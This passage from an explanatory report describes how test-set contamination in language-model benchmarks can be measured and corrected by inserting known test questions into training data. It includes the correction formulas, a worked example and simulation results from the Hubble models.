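The Hubble check for interference avoids the circularity because Wei and colleagues pretrained three comparison models from scratch, each with one kind of inserted material. Each model had 1 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Together the three runs took about 3,400 A100-hours, less than half as many as one 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens. The runs can't reveal interference that appears only in larger models, or interference between two benchmarks, because all the test sets were in the same model's training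 data.

### Correcting scores by spiking the training data

A developer could measure contamination in the model it plans to release, without training a second one. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* that developers insert some randomly chosen test questions into the training data a known number of times and keep others out. The developer then knows which of these questions the model saw, and can use them to estimate how much unintended leaks raised the rest of the score.

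The correction can use two predictions for each question. The first, m, is the probability that the question leaked. To estimate it, the developer runs a detector such as Min-K%++ on the spiked and withheld questions, then fits a curve that converts the detector's scores into probabilities. The second, c, is the probability that the model would have answered correctly without a leak. To estimate it, the developer can use another language model's confidence in the right answer as a guide to difficulty, after calibrating it on questions known to be clean.

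If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, there are three ways to correct the score:

weighted score = sum of (1 − m) × y / sum of (1 − m)

imputed score = average of c

combined score = average of [m × c + (1 − m) × y]

The weighted score gives less weight to questions that probably leaked. The imputed score uses only the predictions, not the model's actual answers. The combined score uses the actual answer when a question looks clean and the prediction when it looks leaked.

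Suppose a test has four questions. Two look clean (m = 0.1), and the model gets one right and one wrong. The other two look leaked (m = 0.9), and it gets both right. The uncorrected score is 75%. If c is 0.5 for the clean questions and 0.4 for the leaked ones, the weighted score is 55%, the imputed score 45% and the combined score 48%.

#### How well the correction works

Wei, Li and colleagues tested the method on the 8-billion-parameter Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens. They used half of the inserted and withheld questions (about 4,000) for calibration and drew simulated tests of 500 questions from the rest. In each test, 30% of the questions had leaked. They measured error against the standard model's score on the same test. The table gives the root-mean-square error on MMLU over 1,000 simulations, in percentage points.

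| Leaked questions | Uncorrected | Weighted | Imputed | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium difficulty, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 10.5 | 15.4 |

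The combined score works very well when leaks are heavy and unrelated to difficulty. With one copy, correction hardly helps, but there is little inflation to remove. It does much worse when the leaked questions are unusually easy or hard. If they are easy, the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway, so every correction makes the score less accurate. Developers may not know which case they face, since the questions that spread most widely online may be neither random nor typical.

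The simulation favours the method in other ways. All the leaks are exact copies, and the calibration questions leaked in the same way as the test questions. For clean questions, the researchers also used the standard model's answers in place of the contaminated model's, which removes ordinary differences between two training runs. They count any benefit to questions that didn't leak as real learning and don't try to correct for it.

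#### What developers would have to do

Calibrating m requires very few spiked questions. Ten were enough in the simulation because the curve has only two adjustable values. Ten questions would be nearly useless as a fresh test set, since the score of a model that answers half of such questions correctly would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Predicting c requires several hundred questions, so the weighted score is the option that needs the fewest.

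Developers may not need to insert questions from every benchmark. Wei, Li and colleagues also calibrated a detector on Wikipedia passages and applied it to three benchmarks. With heavy contamination, the weighted score's error on MMLU was 5.5 points with Wikipedia calibration, 4.7 with MMLU calibration and 13.1 without correction. But with 16 copies, the Wikipedia version did slightly worse than no correction (6.9 points compared with 6.4). A calibration set that works across benchmarks would be useful because developers can't add spiked text to a finished model when a new benchmark appears.

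Spiking requires negligible extra computing, and the small difference between Bordt and Pawelczyk's two models suggests that a few insertions need not harm performance. But the developer has to cooperate by choosing the questions at random before training, keeping a record of the copies, protecting the withheld questions from other leaks and no longer using the spiked ones as test material. Wei, Li and colleagues also want developers to release the spiked data so that outside auditors can check the corrections. As evidence that some developers would agree, they point to Apertus, an open model whose developers deliberately inserted marked text to study memorization.
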